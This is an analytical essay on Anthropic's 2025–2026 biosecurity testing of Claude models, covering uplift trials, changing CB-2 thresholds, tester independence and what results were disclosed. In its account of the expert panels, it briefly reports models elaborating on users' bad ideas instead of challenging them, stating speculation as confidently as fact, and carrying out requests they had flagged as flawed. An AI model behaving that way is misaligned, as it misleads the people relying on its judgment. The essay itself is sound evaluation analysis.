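Anthropic pre-registered two results for the Opus 4.5 trial that it would treat as an important sign of increasing capability: an uplift ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. The group with Opus 4.5 averaged 66.8%, 1.97 times the control group's score. This implies that the control group averaged about 34%, and that the Opus 4.5 group fell about one percentage point short of a ratio of 2. If one of its ten members had scored about ten points higher, the ratio would have exceeded the threshold.

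Anthropic also reported that people with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 40.3% and people with Opus 4 averaged 49.8%, which were 1.32 and 1.82 times their control groups' scores. Opus 4.5 was barely more helpful than Opus 4 by ratio, but the published figures imply that it added about 33 points to its control group's score, compared with about 22 for Opus 4. The two measures differ because the control group in the later trial scored higher, probably because everyone had four days instead of two.

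Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed the ASL-4 threshold. Its system card says in one passage that current models are "significantly far away" from that threshold, but in another that ruling out the threshold was less clear than the company would like. The second description fits the trial better. The expert who questioned Opus 4.5 for two days also judged some of its ideas for enhanced biological threats to be credible, unlike those of earlier models.

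Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures in April 2026. That would have met the threshold of 4.5 from five months earlier, but Anthropic had lowered it to 1.8. It said the trial used a known, published protocol, so only a very good result would be notable. It had also warned in November that it might change the threshold, and a protocol with four critical failures is still useless as written. These reasons make the stricter threshold defensible, but a reader who saw only the April result would not learn that the model had met the earlier one.

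Anthropic had also changed the trial's purpose. In November it was a test for ASL-4, but by April Anthropic had listed it under known biological weapons, the subject of the lower CB-1 threshold. The improvement therefore no longer counted directly towards the higher threshold. The change makes sense for a task with a published answer, but it left the higher threshold more dependent on expert opinion.

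Progress from model to model was uneven. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 critical errors, more than the 5.6 the April card gives for the group with the older Opus 4.5 (originally reported as 5.8). Anthropic noted that the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day, although everyone had 16 working hours. Refusals may also have contributed to the difference, because Anthropic labelled only the Mythos Preview version in the April comparison as helpful-only. Each group had ten to twelve people, so chance could also account for some of the difference.

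Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write protocols without a biologist in five runs, with extra tools. Those protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, and all scored at or above the median for people using the model. The biologists apparently added little to what Claude could write by itself. If so, someone with less training might be able to get a similar document from the model, though a PhD biologist would still be more likely to notice its errors.

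### From ASL-4 to CB-2

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it stopped using AI Safety Levels to name capability thresholds but kept them as names for sets of safeguards. The new CB-1 threshold is close to the old ASL-3 threshold but doesn't cover radiological and nuclear weapons. CB-2 replaced the ASL-4 threshold but differs from it, and Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 again between April and June.

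| Threshold | Who gets the help | What kind of help counts |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Significant help to create or obtain, and deploy, non-novel weapons |
| ASL-4, 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes | Substantial uplift, for example through novel designs, much faster work or far lower technical barriers |
| CB-2, April 2026 | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | Significant help with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |
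| CB-2, June 2026 | Well-resourced teams | Replacing the scarce, world-leading expertise needed for a novel weapon with potential for catastrophic harm |

Anthropic had admitted in April that Mythos Preview and many other models already met its threshold if it was read literally, because they gave expert teams "significant help" in the sense of making them more productive. The company said it had meant much greater help, comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the policy to match. It did so in June. Because Anthropic had announced the problem before it released Mythos 5, the revision doesn't look like a response to that model's results.

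The change in wording still made a large difference to the verdict. Under the 2025 wording, substantially accelerating existing work could count as crossing the ASL-4 threshold. Under the June wording, a model can make an expert team much faster and remain below CB-2, as long as the team still needs its rare specialists. The June wording is broader in one respect, since it doesn't require a weapon more destructive than past catastrophes.

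### What the April panel could judge

More than a dozen specialists, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, worked through weapon scenarios with Mythos Preview. They rated the uplift it gave and the feasibility of the resulting plan. The median uplift rating was 2, meaning the model gave specific, useful information and saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave a 3, meaning its help was equivalent to consulting a knowledgeable specialist.

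Anthropic had decided that a median rating of 2 would be a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability, and that only top ratings from at least a third of the experts would suggest CB-2. No expert gave a 4, the top rating, so the result fell well short of the CB-2 threshold. However, experts who don't know what the best people in their field would have said can't give a 4 with confidence, so their ratings are partly guesses.

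Several experts noticed that Claude helped most with subjects they knew least about, but one of them cautioned that they might simply have been worse at spotting its mistakes in those subjects. If so, the experts' ratings would overstate the help. The model stated speculative predictions as confidently as established facts, which would make such mistakes harder to catch.

The panel quite consistently complained that the model favoured complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, and that it tended to elaborate on a user's bad idea instead of challenging it. One evaluator said some of its technical suggestions would have guaranteed failure.

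Anthropic then gave similar scenarios to ten PhD biologists without weapons experience. Graders found technical gaps in even their best plans, whereas the experts on the panel had consistently produced largely feasible ones. This suggests that a feasible plan still depended on the user's expertise. But Anthropic reported no control group for this exercise, which it called an uplift trial, and did not report what the experts could have done without Claude.

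### Did the evidence support both statements about Mythos 5?

In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, for general use with additional safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, for restricted groups of users. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could probably accelerate well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It concluded that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this decision much less clear than for earlier models.

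The experts described Mythos 5 as the strongest model they had evaluated, and several independently said it did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant. Deloitte's panel found it more capable than Mythos Preview and better at criticising its own work. Chemistry experts rated its help at or near specialist level in a few areas, and occasionally close to world-leading.

Like the earlier expert sessions, the panels had no control group working without Claude. The chemistry trial had a control group of only three people. Anthropic reported significant uplift over that group but did not publish the scores.

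Frontier Design helped run an exercise in which biologists planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. This let Anthropic test advanced biological planning without asking anyone to design a weapon. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and three were general microbiologists. Each biologist had access to Mythos 5 and worked with an expert in using language models.

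Two of the three generalist teams scored higher than every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. The teams did it in 16 hours, or two working days, which would make them about 36 times as fast.

Anthropic thought the result suggested that Claude had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is plausible, but nobody did the task without Claude, so it isn't clear how large the advantage was without it. With only six teams, the ranking is also quite uncertain. If generalists and specialists were equally good with Claude, generalists would take the top two places about one time in five. This would happen less often if specialists kept a large advantage, so the result is evidence against a large advantage, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. The speed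 estimate depends on how accurately the graders guessed the time people would have taken.

The main evidence for the second statement is that Mythos 5 kept failing at what a world-leading expert would be hired to do. It recombined published ideas well but rarely produced any that reviewers considered new. It sometimes identified a flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway. It also underestimated how much small problems accumulate over a long project. In the weapon-scenario trial, each team had a PhD biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models, and close examination found critical gaps in every plan. The teams reported that the model helped least with acquiring and producing a weapon.

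Both statements can be true, because a model could speed up a team without being able to replace its best scientist. The first is probably right, since expert testimony and the crop exercise both support it, and Anthropic claimed only that a team would work faster and have a better chance of success.

The second is harder to accept with confidence. Anthropic found that the model could not replace most forms of world-class expertise, but thought it might now be able to do so in a few areas. Anthropic defines CB-2 in terms of a team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. If a team lacked only one such specialist, and Claude could do that person's job, the model could cross the threshold for that team without being a world-class expert in general.

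Anthropic would presumably answer mainly that a team needs help at every stage from design to use, and every complete plan in the scenario trial had gaps. That is reasonable evidence about teams like the five tested, but weaker evidence about a state programme that already has good scientists and could spend months correcting the model's errors. The June tests therefore support the claim that the model has not been shown to cross CB-2 better than the claim that it does not cross it.

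In addition to relying on the verdict, Anthropic gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restrict advanced biology research and began a programme to give vetted users access to Mythos 5's biology abilities. It also acknowledged that a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting the model without its safeguards, for instance by stealing it. Overall, it rated the risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model and with significant uncertainty.

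### Models released without new human tests

Anthropic sometimes uses only automated tests, as it did with Opus 4.1, if it judges that a new model is no more capable than one it has already tested. In February 2026, it compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 and concluded that Sonnet 4.6 had not reached the ASL-4 threshold. It noted in particular that Sonnet 4.6 had not crossed Anthropic's threshold on a set of short computational biology tasks. Two months later, Anthropic dropped those tasks because of concerns about how they were specified and scored. It said the tests it was dropping had played only a very limited role in earlier decisions.

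Anthropic made similar comparisons for later models. It judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Mythos Preview, and it placed Claude Sonnet 5 behind its more capable Opus and Mythos models.

Anthropic's decision to hold no expert sessions or uplift trials for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is more doubtful. Anthropic judged that the model was no more capable than Mythos 5, but on the automated tests Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes better. It scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test, compared with 56% for Mythos 5. It also did slightly better overall on a task from the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, which asks a model to design and assess RNA sequences. Dyno scores the answers against unpublished measurements, so this is one of the few tests of novel biological work with an objective answer, though it covers only a small part of a weapons project.

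Anthropic ranked Opus 5 lower partly because of a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins for a harmless purpose. Mythos 5 produced all 30. In one run, Opus 5 produced 17 after giving up part of the goal, and in another it produced none because it got stuck checking its own work.

Those failures are relevant, since a long project needs more than good answers to separate questions. But the comparison used one run of Mythos 5 and two of an early version of Opus 5. As a result of the decision, Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same level of protection as Opus 4.8, and did not report applying the extra biology restrictions it had placed on Fable 5. A few days of questioning by experts would have helped check whether the automated scores or the protein experiment gave the better picture.

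### The September 2026 tests

Anthropic resumed testing with human experts for Claude Mythos 5.1. Biology experts gave the model a median uplift rating of 2, and those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic did not explain the third chemist's rating, so the chemistry results are hard to interpret.

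Frontier Design Group repeated the crop exercise with five teams. This time the two specialist teams scored slightly higher, although graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Such a reversal is to be expected with small groups of similar ability. It weakens the June result as evidence that generalists do better, but supports the more modest claim that Claude brings them close to specialists. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

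The specialists still noticed things that the generalists and Claude missed. In one case, they saw that several protective changes to the crop would interfere with one another, a problem missing from the model's output. CB-2 now depends on this kind of judgment, which a rubric written in advance could easily omit.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2, but it kept the expanded biology safeguards. The conclusion rests mostly on weaknesses that people saw in the model's strategic judgment, original ideas and technical calibration. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticised this reliance on human judgment. A later model could improve in all three areas without much change in any automated score, and Anthropic would find out only if it asked experts to assess that model.

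## Who ran the tests, and how independent were they?

Outside specialists wrote many of the questions Anthropic uses to judge Claude's biological abilities, and they graded the plans in its uplift trials. But Anthropic chose the specialists, set the trials' danger thresholds and decided what the results meant. This arrangement evidently still produced unwelcome findings, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025. However, the public might never have known if a specialist had disagreed with the company's conclusion.

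### The outside firms

Gryphon Scientific, the biosecurity firm that questioned Claude in 2023, had several AI clients. Casagrande wrote that it worked with developers of both leading and "niche" language models, and that besides red-teaming, it ran controlled experiments and developed biosecurity policies.

In April 2024, the accounting and consulting group Deloitte announced that its consulting business Deloitte Consulting LLP had bought "substantially all of the assets" of Gryphon (Deloitte, 2024). By early 2025, Deloitte was grading Anthropic's uplift trials and putting questions to its models.

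Sepal AI and Mercor supplied participants for the trials. Anthropic did not report that either company helped with the design or the grading.

Other organisations helped build automated tests. SecureBio wrote the multiple-choice virology test, a test involving the security screening of DNA orders, and "creative biology" questions about engineering harmless organisms. It also developed the long virology tasks with Deloitte and Signature Science. Faculty, an AI company, worked with Anthropic on the short computational biology tasks, and specialists from Faculty and Anthropic read the models' work by hand.

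Tests written by outside groups can still be hard to interpret or measure the wrong skill. Opus 4 averaged 45% on the creative biology questions, but there were no scores from human experts to compare it with, only a guess by SecureBio's researchers that experts would get about 10%. Anthropic could not say what score would indicate a dangerous level of ability. It also found that models could do very well on some of Faculty's tasks by looking up or remembering published answers, although the tasks were meant to test new analysis.

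### Did Gryphon's staff test Claude in 2025?

Some of the Deloitte staff who questioned Anthropic's Opus 4 probably came from Gryphon, but neither company has confirmed it. When Deloitte bought Gryphon, it said that the firm's multidisciplinary team would join Deloitte. On a later web page, Deloitte said that Gryphon's work would continue and described one of its own researchers as formerly of Gryphon. Anthropic said the Deloitte staff who questioned Opus 4 had extensive biosecurity experience, which fits Gryphon's people well.

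However, neither Deloitte announcement mentions Anthropic, and Anthropic's system cards do not name the Deloitte staff. Around a year passed between Deloitte's purchase of Gryphon and the 2025 tests, so some of Gryphon's specialists could have left or moved to other projects. Deloitte may also have had its own biosecurity experts.

If the same people did both rounds, they could compare Opus 4 with the 2023 models from experience, which would make their report of a substantial change more valuable. But one small group would also have shaped much of Anthropic's evidence for two years. If it missed a route to a weapon in 2023, it might well have missed it again.

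### Who controlled the Opus 4 trial

| Part of the trial | Who did it | What Anthropic did not report |
|---|---|---|
| Set the question | Anthropic, based on its Responsible Scaling Policy | Whether outsiders shaped this trial's version |
| Wrote the rubric | Deloitte updated it | Who wrote the original |
| Recruited participants | Sepal AI and Mercor | How they selected people |
| Supplied the model | Anthropic, with safeguards removed | Which version of Opus 4 |
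| Ran the trial | Anthropic | Who assigned people to groups and supervised them |
| Graded the plans | Deloitte | The number of graders, and whether they knew who had used Claude |
| Set the threshold | Anthropic | Whether outsiders reviewed its threat analysis |
| Interpreted the result | Anthropic, after consulting outside experts on all its final test results | Who the experts were and what they advised |
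| Decided on safeguards | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | How much weight they gave the trial |
| Published the result | Anthropic | Whether Deloitte approved the account |

Deloitte gave plans written with Opus 4 an average score of 63%, and Anthropic decided how worrying that was. Anthropic's decision mattered at least as much as the scoring because it depended on a limit of 2.8 for the uplift ratio, which came from what Anthropic called "our threat analysis". If the limit had been 2.5, the same scores would have put Opus 4 above it.

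Anthropic reported that its outside partners also helped set the upper and lower thresholds for the tasks it built with Faculty. It did not report such help with the thresholds for the uplift trial.

Anthropic did have internal checks. Its Alignment Stress Testing team criticised the report, which was based on the highest scores any version of the model had achieved. The report also went to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. These checks make a careless decision less likely, but they don't replace an outside opinion, because the teams that wrote and criticised the report both work for Anthropic.

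Anthropic still did more than most of its rivals. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. It listed none for OpenAI, perhaps because OpenAI's published trial tested the much older GPT-4. The Anthropic entry cites the company's Opus 4 system card, so it shows that Anthropic disclosed who did the recruiting and grading, but it does not independently check how well they did it.

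### What independence would mean

A tester can be independent in some ways and not in others. A specialist might be paid by the developer but free to publish anything, or work unpaid but see only what the developer chooses to show. The table treats six aspects of independence separately.

| | 2023 red-teaming | 2025 trials and red-teaming | 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Anthropic hired Gryphon | Anthropic contracted the participants and presumably paid Deloitte | Terms not published |
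| Choice of tester | Anthropic approached Gryphon | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Control of design | Gryphon wrote the questions | Shared, but Anthropic set the uplift thresholds | Shared, but Anthropic set and revised the thresholds |
| Access | No monitoring, but probably some refusals | Models without safeguards; red-teamers also received Anthropic's full assessment | Models without refusals in at least some tests |
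| Freedom to publish | Casagrande gave a public summary | No separate Deloitte report known | No separate contractor report known |
| Say in the conclusion | Gryphon publicly gave its own view | Deloitte advised, Anthropic decided | Experts rated the model, Anthropic decided |

Companies also pay the accountants who audit them, so payment alone does not show that a tester lacks independence. But rules limit what else those accountants can sell to the same client. Deloitte's announcement of the Gryphon purchase ends with a standard notice that some of its services may be unavailable to "attest clients", roughly the companies whose accounts it checks. No similar rule stopped Deloitte from writing questions for Anthropic, grading its trials and advising on the risk of releasing its models.

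Deloitte's access was the strongest part of the 2025 arrangement. It saw Anthropic's complete assessment, including results too sensitive to publish, so it was well placed to notice if the public account left out something important. Readers can't tell whether its contract would have allowed it to say so.

Casagrande's 2023 statement shows that a contractor could say some things in public. He wrote that the models had "surprised and dismayed" him, but he described the statement as a summary of what could be shared, so he was clearly withholding details. Amodei had already given the Senate a similar warning, so the statement is limited evidence of how freely Casagrande could speak. A contractor publicly arguing that Anthropic had misjudged a model's biological risk would be stronger evidence of such freedom, but no such case is known.

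It is difficult for outsiders to judge whether the testers had a say in the conclusion. Anthropic's decisions in 2025 matched the findings of Deloitte's experts, whose advice may have been decisive, though the company might have made the same choices without it. A disagreement would be more informative, but Anthropic hasn't reported one.

### Employees as participants

The Anthropic employees who took part in one of the February 2025 trials had a personal stake in the company. Some might have worked especially hard to show what the model could do, while others might have preferred a reassuring result. Deloitte's grading protected the trial against generous marking, but not against participants trying unusually hard or too little.

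Including employees probably made little difference to the average uplift, which was similar among participants from Sepal AI. It matters more for the best individual score, which came from an employee and may be a poor guide to what an ordinary novice could do. In May, all the participants were outsiders.

### Deloitte's overlapping roles

In May 2025, Anthropic listed six kinds of biological test for the ASL-3 threshold, and Deloitte had a part in four of them. Its staff graded the uplift trial with their own updated rubric, questioned the models, wrote the 33 questions about biological weapons and helped develop the long virology tasks. Earlier that year, Deloitte specialists had also worked with Anthropic to collect expert scores for part of a fifth test, SecureBio's virology test. The sixth was a public benchmark from FutureHouse.

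Having one firm do so much of the work had some advantages. Specialists who had questioned a model at length would know which mistakes to look for in a plan, and Anthropic had to trust fewer people with dangerous information.

The drawback is that the results are less independent than they look. If Deloitte's specialists underestimated how hard one step is, they might give it too many marks in the rubric, ask too few questions about it and worry too much when Claude handled it well. Even if the specialists were entirely honest, the three tests would then agree because they shared a mistake.

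Because Deloitte controlled the rubric, it could also change the scale behind its earlier grades. It did so in an update that lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift ratio, which made Anthropic's decision to release the model under ASL-2 look safer in hindsight. But graders also used the updated rubric for Opus 4, and their result helped put that model under stricter safeguards, so there is no clear sign that the change favoured Anthropic. Anthropic could have resolved much of the doubt by asking a second firm to grade a sample of the plans.

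### The case for hired specialists

Few people can judge a weapons plan, and many of them work for governments or for firms that serve governments. A developer that refused to pay testers would have fewer experts to choose from. Those it found might also be less suitable, since volunteers may care more about proving a point than about finishing tedious grading.

Secrecy is a stronger reason, because detailed questions and answers could help an attacker. Anthropic argued in 2023 that this kind of red-teaming therefore needs trusted partners and strong information security. The same reasoning applies to models without safeguards. Anthropic said in 2025 that it gives trusted parties access to these models in limited cases. An academic with an ordinary Claude account could not have repeated the Opus 4 trial.

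People hired to work on Claude are not necessarily trustworthy, though. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people used Claude through Anthropic's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even a relatively unskilled attacker, and that such a person could probably have got a job at one of them before April 2026. Anthropic searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

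Those workers were mostly helping to improve Claude, and nothing suggests that biosecurity specialists or trial participants caused the problem. But the episode weakens the argument that restricting the work to contractors keeps it safe. Anthropic needs to screen testers well whether they are contractors or independent researchers, and it could apply the same screening to both.

### The case against

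The main objection is that a consultancy wants to be hired again. Anthropic hired Gryphon for red-teaming and then for its workshops, and Deloitte, which bought the business, worked on Claude in 2025 and 2026. A firm in that position has a reason to avoid embarrassing its client, but also a reason to find some danger, since a worrying result creates demand for more tests. There is no reason to expect these opposing incentives to cancel out.

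An incentive to please the developer could affect a specialist's work without leading to false findings. The specialist might describe a serious concern in mild terms, or accept a narrow question that leaves out the most worrying case. If the specialist published a separate report, readers could compare it with the developer's summary to look for such problems.

Outside testers can publish separate reports even in biology. SecureBio has published its own assessment of OpenAI models, including its views on their weaknesses, evidently without giving dangerous instructions. It concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical biosecurity concern, partly because it had not systematically tested whether users could get around the safeguards. Similar reports on Claude from Deloitte would answer much of the objection, even if Anthropic paid for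 them.

Researchers can also study Claude in projects that Anthropic doesn't run. Scale Labs worked with SecureBio and researchers from Oxford and UC Berkeley on the study in which novices did biology tasks on a computer. Claude Opus 4 was one of several models the novices could use. The researchers controlled the comparison, but because participants could switch between companies' models, the result doesn't show how much Claude contributed. The study also isn't completely separate from Anthropic's own testing, because SecureBio worked on both.

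Outsiders can do useful work with published information alone. Ho and Berg didn't need Anthropic's approval for their Epoch AI review, so they were free to disagree with the ASL-3 decision, but they couldn't examine the plans or check the grades. Independence from the developer often conflicts with access to its evidence, which is why Anthropic's 2023 proposal was important.

### The impartial testers Anthropic asked for

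In July 2023, Anthropic called for impartial third parties that could protect sensitive information and act as intermediaries between developers, governments and others with an interest in the results. It also wanted more independent groups to do this kind of red-teaming and offered to support them.

Government institutes come closest to independence because, unlike paid contractors, they don't depend on a developer hiring them again for their income. The US AI Safety Institute (later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Opus 4 before its release for dangers including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic promised them a minimally redacted copy of its report on the model's capabilities, and it has said that governments know things about attackers' plans and intentions that companies do not. It also relied on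 the two institutes to analyze chemical risks and on the US National Nuclear Security Administration to analyze nuclear and radiological ones. But Anthropic called its work with the institutes voluntary, and it retained the final decision. It reported in its system card that they had tested Opus 4 but did not give their findings, so the public learned little about whether they agreed with the company. Governments can also have their own interests, such as helping domestic companies or keeping knowledge of weapons secret.

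Private testing organisations have grown too. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) reported that SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025. They described its field as moving from one-off projects towards "something closer to an ecosystem". That growth helps with the shortage of expertise, but testers may still not be impartial if developers choose whom to admit and what to reveal.

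Anthropic's proposal has therefore been only partly fulfilled. Outside testers now examine Claude before release, and some do not depend on Anthropic's fees. For biology, however, no impartial body still routinely sees the confidential evidence and publishes its own verdict.

### Outside reviews in 2026

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, it began publishing Risk Reports, which set out its overall case that the risks from its models are acceptable. Anthropic said it aimed to have "credible, independent external parties" review them. A Risk Report is more useful to review than a single trial because the reviewer can question the whole argument, including the choice of thresholds.

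According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy requires a third party to review a report only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. GovAI called the first condition a very high bar. Anthropic therefore has considerable influence over whether the requirement applies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand an outside review, but The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Trust had not done so.

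Anthropic has nevertheless allowed one detailed public review. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the February Risk Report's argument about AI systems automating research and development. METR published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between them, and said it would publish another if changes to Anthropic's public report materially affected its opinions. METR therefore had its own public verdict that it could revise, which Deloitte's specialists did not visibly have.

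METR's review did not cover biology, although Anthropic's Risk Reports discuss biological weapons at length and Anthropic has given novel chemical and biological weapons their own chapter. SecureBio, which has written a report on one of the Risk Reports, is the best candidate to do a similar review of biology. Its report describes how an outside assessor could reach public conclusions if Anthropic provided all the confidential data behind its decision and answered follow-up questions. The assessor could check, for example, whether the experts' full comments were as reassuring as Anthropic's summary. SecureBio knows the subject well, but it would sometimes be reviewing results from tests it helped write.

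For its August Risk Report, Anthropic also used a version of Claude Mythos 5 to check whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. The model had access to internal documents, staff messages and code, which is probably more than most human outsiders have had. Anthropic published the model's criticisms, including one that part of the report was more reassuring than the full evidence justified. The review may have caught mistakes, but it wasn't independent, because Anthropic made the model.

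### A European standard for comparison

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic has signed, offers an outside standard for comparison. For the most serious risks, developers are expected to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models, as well as testing the models themselves. The code allows exceptions, such as when a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or when a developer has looked for suitable evaluators and can't find any. It was published in July 2025, after the Opus 4 trial, so that trial could not have breached it.

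Deloitte would probably have met a requirement in May 2025 that testers be qualified, and it had enough access to do serious work. Its independence is more debatable, because it was a repeat contractor and its advice rested partly on tests it had helped write. The US and UK institutes better fit the idea of an independent evaluator. Their testing of Opus 4 suggests that Anthropic's practice was already fairly close to the standard, although the results were not public.

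The independence of the testing was less clear for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Anthropic gave outside parties a nearly final version to review for dangers such as those from the model acting autonomously, but did not disclose a similar review of chemical and biological risks. Outside experts, including Frontier Design Group in the crop exercise, supplied evidence for Anthropic's assessment but did not publish their own. Some outside commentators who agreed that the model was below the CB-2 threshold still found the lack of a third-party assessment highly concerning. Their objection is reasonable because other experts might have read the same evidence differently.

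## How much of the results did Anthropic disclose?

Anthropic published no scores from its first outside biosecurity tests in 2023. By 2025 it was publishing average scores, danger thresholds and an explanation of its decisions. But its specialists' reports, the rubric for its uplift trials and full sets of participants' scores are not known to be public. Much of the missing material would be dangerous to publish, but Anthropic could safely disclose some of it, such as what the ± sign beside the scores means.

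### Disclosure from 2023 to 2026

| | July 2023 post | February 2025 card | May 2025 card | 2026 cards and Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers' names | None | Firms | Firms | Several firms |
| Sample size | More than 150 hours; number of experts missing | Missing for the uplift trials | 8 to 10 people per group | Exact numbers for most trials |
| Method | Brief outline | Time limit, tools and comparison group | Same, plus recruiting firms | Outline of each trial |
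| Scores | None | Averages and one individual score | Averages and ratios | Averages or ratings for most tests; none for the June chemistry trial |
| Uncertainty | None | ± without a definition | ± without a definition | Described in words for the overall risk |
| Thresholds | None | 80% average; ratios of 2.8 and 5 | Ratios of 2.8 and 5; raw uplift of 0.8 | Numerical for some tests in April; none for the June trials |
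| Experts' own report | None | Short summary | Short summary | Summaries and some individual ratings |
| Reasoning | Conclusions only | Brief explanation | Longer explanation | Full argument about risk |

In 2023, Anthropic shared its findings mainly with people it chose, calling the details "highly sensitive". It offered to brief governments, other AI companies and new testing organisations, and was piloting a process for reporting such risks, and ways to reduce them, to others in the field.

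The February 2025 card was the biggest step forward in disclosure. Anthropic named the firm that graded the plans, gave the average scores and included the criterion it had registered in advance. It didn't say how many people took part or explain the ± figures for the uplift trials. Elsewhere in the same card, it reported exact numbers for a programming test (4 of 30 attempts succeeded) and labelled the error bars on a chart about Claude's reasoning as 95% confidence intervals, so the omissions look more like oversights than deliberate secrecy.

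In May, Anthropic added a range for the group sizes and a chart of the critical failures, but dropped the 80% criterion. Someone who read only the May card would not know that Anthropic had registered a different test in advance, or that Claude Opus 4's 63% average fell short of it. Anthropic revised the card in July and September 2025, adding a footnote and correcting figures from an unrelated coding test, but the card still doesn't define the ± sign.

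Anthropic's 2026 publications give more detail about the human tests, including exact group sizes, average numbers of critical failures and some individual experts' ratings. Its Risk Reports also set out the whole argument about risk, which readers of the earlier cards had to piece together. But in June 2026 Anthropic set no numerical thresholds for the human tests of Claude Mythos 5 and published no scores from the chemistry trial. Those numbers would have been especially useful because Anthropic called its decision about the model much less clear than earlier ones.

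Deloitte's judgments are the hardest part of the 2025 evidence to check. In its passages on the expert sessions, Anthropic condensed the detailed reports into two sentences of findings in February and three in May. Casagrande's 2023 statement is probably still the fullest public account by a biosecurity specialist Anthropic hired.

### What Anthropic withholds, and from whom

Anthropic's policy in both 2025 cards is to withhold some of its thresholds and results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because it considers them too sensitive to publish. It gives the complete assessment to its outside red-teamers and to the partners who evaluate models before release. These recipients could notice a serious distortion in the public account, but that helps readers little unless the recipients are free to speak publicly.

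Anthropic did not mark omissions in its account of the biological tests, so readers can't tell whether it withheld one number or several entire tests. The published results for Opus 4 were mixed, so another result could have changed how worrying they looked. Anthropic could have listed each withheld test under a general name and noted whether the result raised or lowered its concern.

The US National Nuclear Security Administration gives Anthropic only general measures and guidance from its nuclear weapons tests of Claude, and Anthropic does not publish the results. The public therefore learns even less than it does about biology. But an agency that does not sell AI models controls the most sensitive nuclear details, whereas Anthropic largely decides what is too dangerous to reveal about biology.

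### Would the missing details help an attacker?

Publishing a test can create an *information hazard*, where the information itself could help someone cause harm. It can also create an *attention hazard* by showing people that a particular kind of misuse is worth trying. Both are good reasons to withhold some results, but they apply much more strongly to some details than others.

In March 2025, two months before the Opus 4 card, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, published an *Issue Brief* reflecting preliminary thinking among its member firms about how much to disclose. It sorts information from biological safety tests into three tiers: public, shared among trusted experts, and private. The table applies that advice to the Opus 4 trial.

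| Information | Danger in publishing it | Frontier Model Forum's advice | May 2025 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' plans | High | Restrict hazardous content | Missing |
| Full rubric | High | Trusted experts or private | Missing |
| Steps where Claude helped most | Moderate | Trusted experts | General remarks only |
| Example task with sensitive details removed | Low | Public | Missing |
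| Participants' education and AI experience | Low | Public | Missing, except that they were novices |
| Group sizes | None | Public | Range only |
| Meaning of ± | None | Public | Missing |
| Number of graders, blinding and agreement | None | Public, as part of the analysis method | Missing |
| Contract terms | None | No advice | Missing |

There is a very strong case for keeping the plans and the rubric secret. The rubric covers the key steps in acquiring a weapon, so an attacker could use it to check a plan. A description of the critical failures could be even more useful to an attacker, because it might show which mistakes to correct. Anthropic has published the number of critical failures, which would give an attacker almost no help of this kind.

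Withholding the scores for each step is also reasonable. If Claude helped a lot with one part of the process and very little with another, those scores would show an attacker when to rely on it. Without them, the average of 63% is harder to interpret, because readers can't tell whether the missing marks came from small details or the most difficult steps.

None of this applies to the group sizes. The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing a study's limitations, including its statistical power (its ability to detect a real effect). Readers can't judge power without knowing how many people took part, and they can't tell how precise the averages are without knowing what the ± sign means. Publishing one anonymous score per participant would have answered both questions. If the May trial had a single control group, that would have meant publishing only 24 to 30 numbers, which would have contained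 no biological information.

Participants' backgrounds are slightly more sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum generally recommends publishing them, but notes that some testers may prefer to be vague if the results could attract attention. A report that people with a particular degree had done very well might encourage others with that degree. Anthropic described the participants' backgrounds in its separate safeguards report, at least for a later version of the February trial, so it evidently didn't consider that information dangerous.

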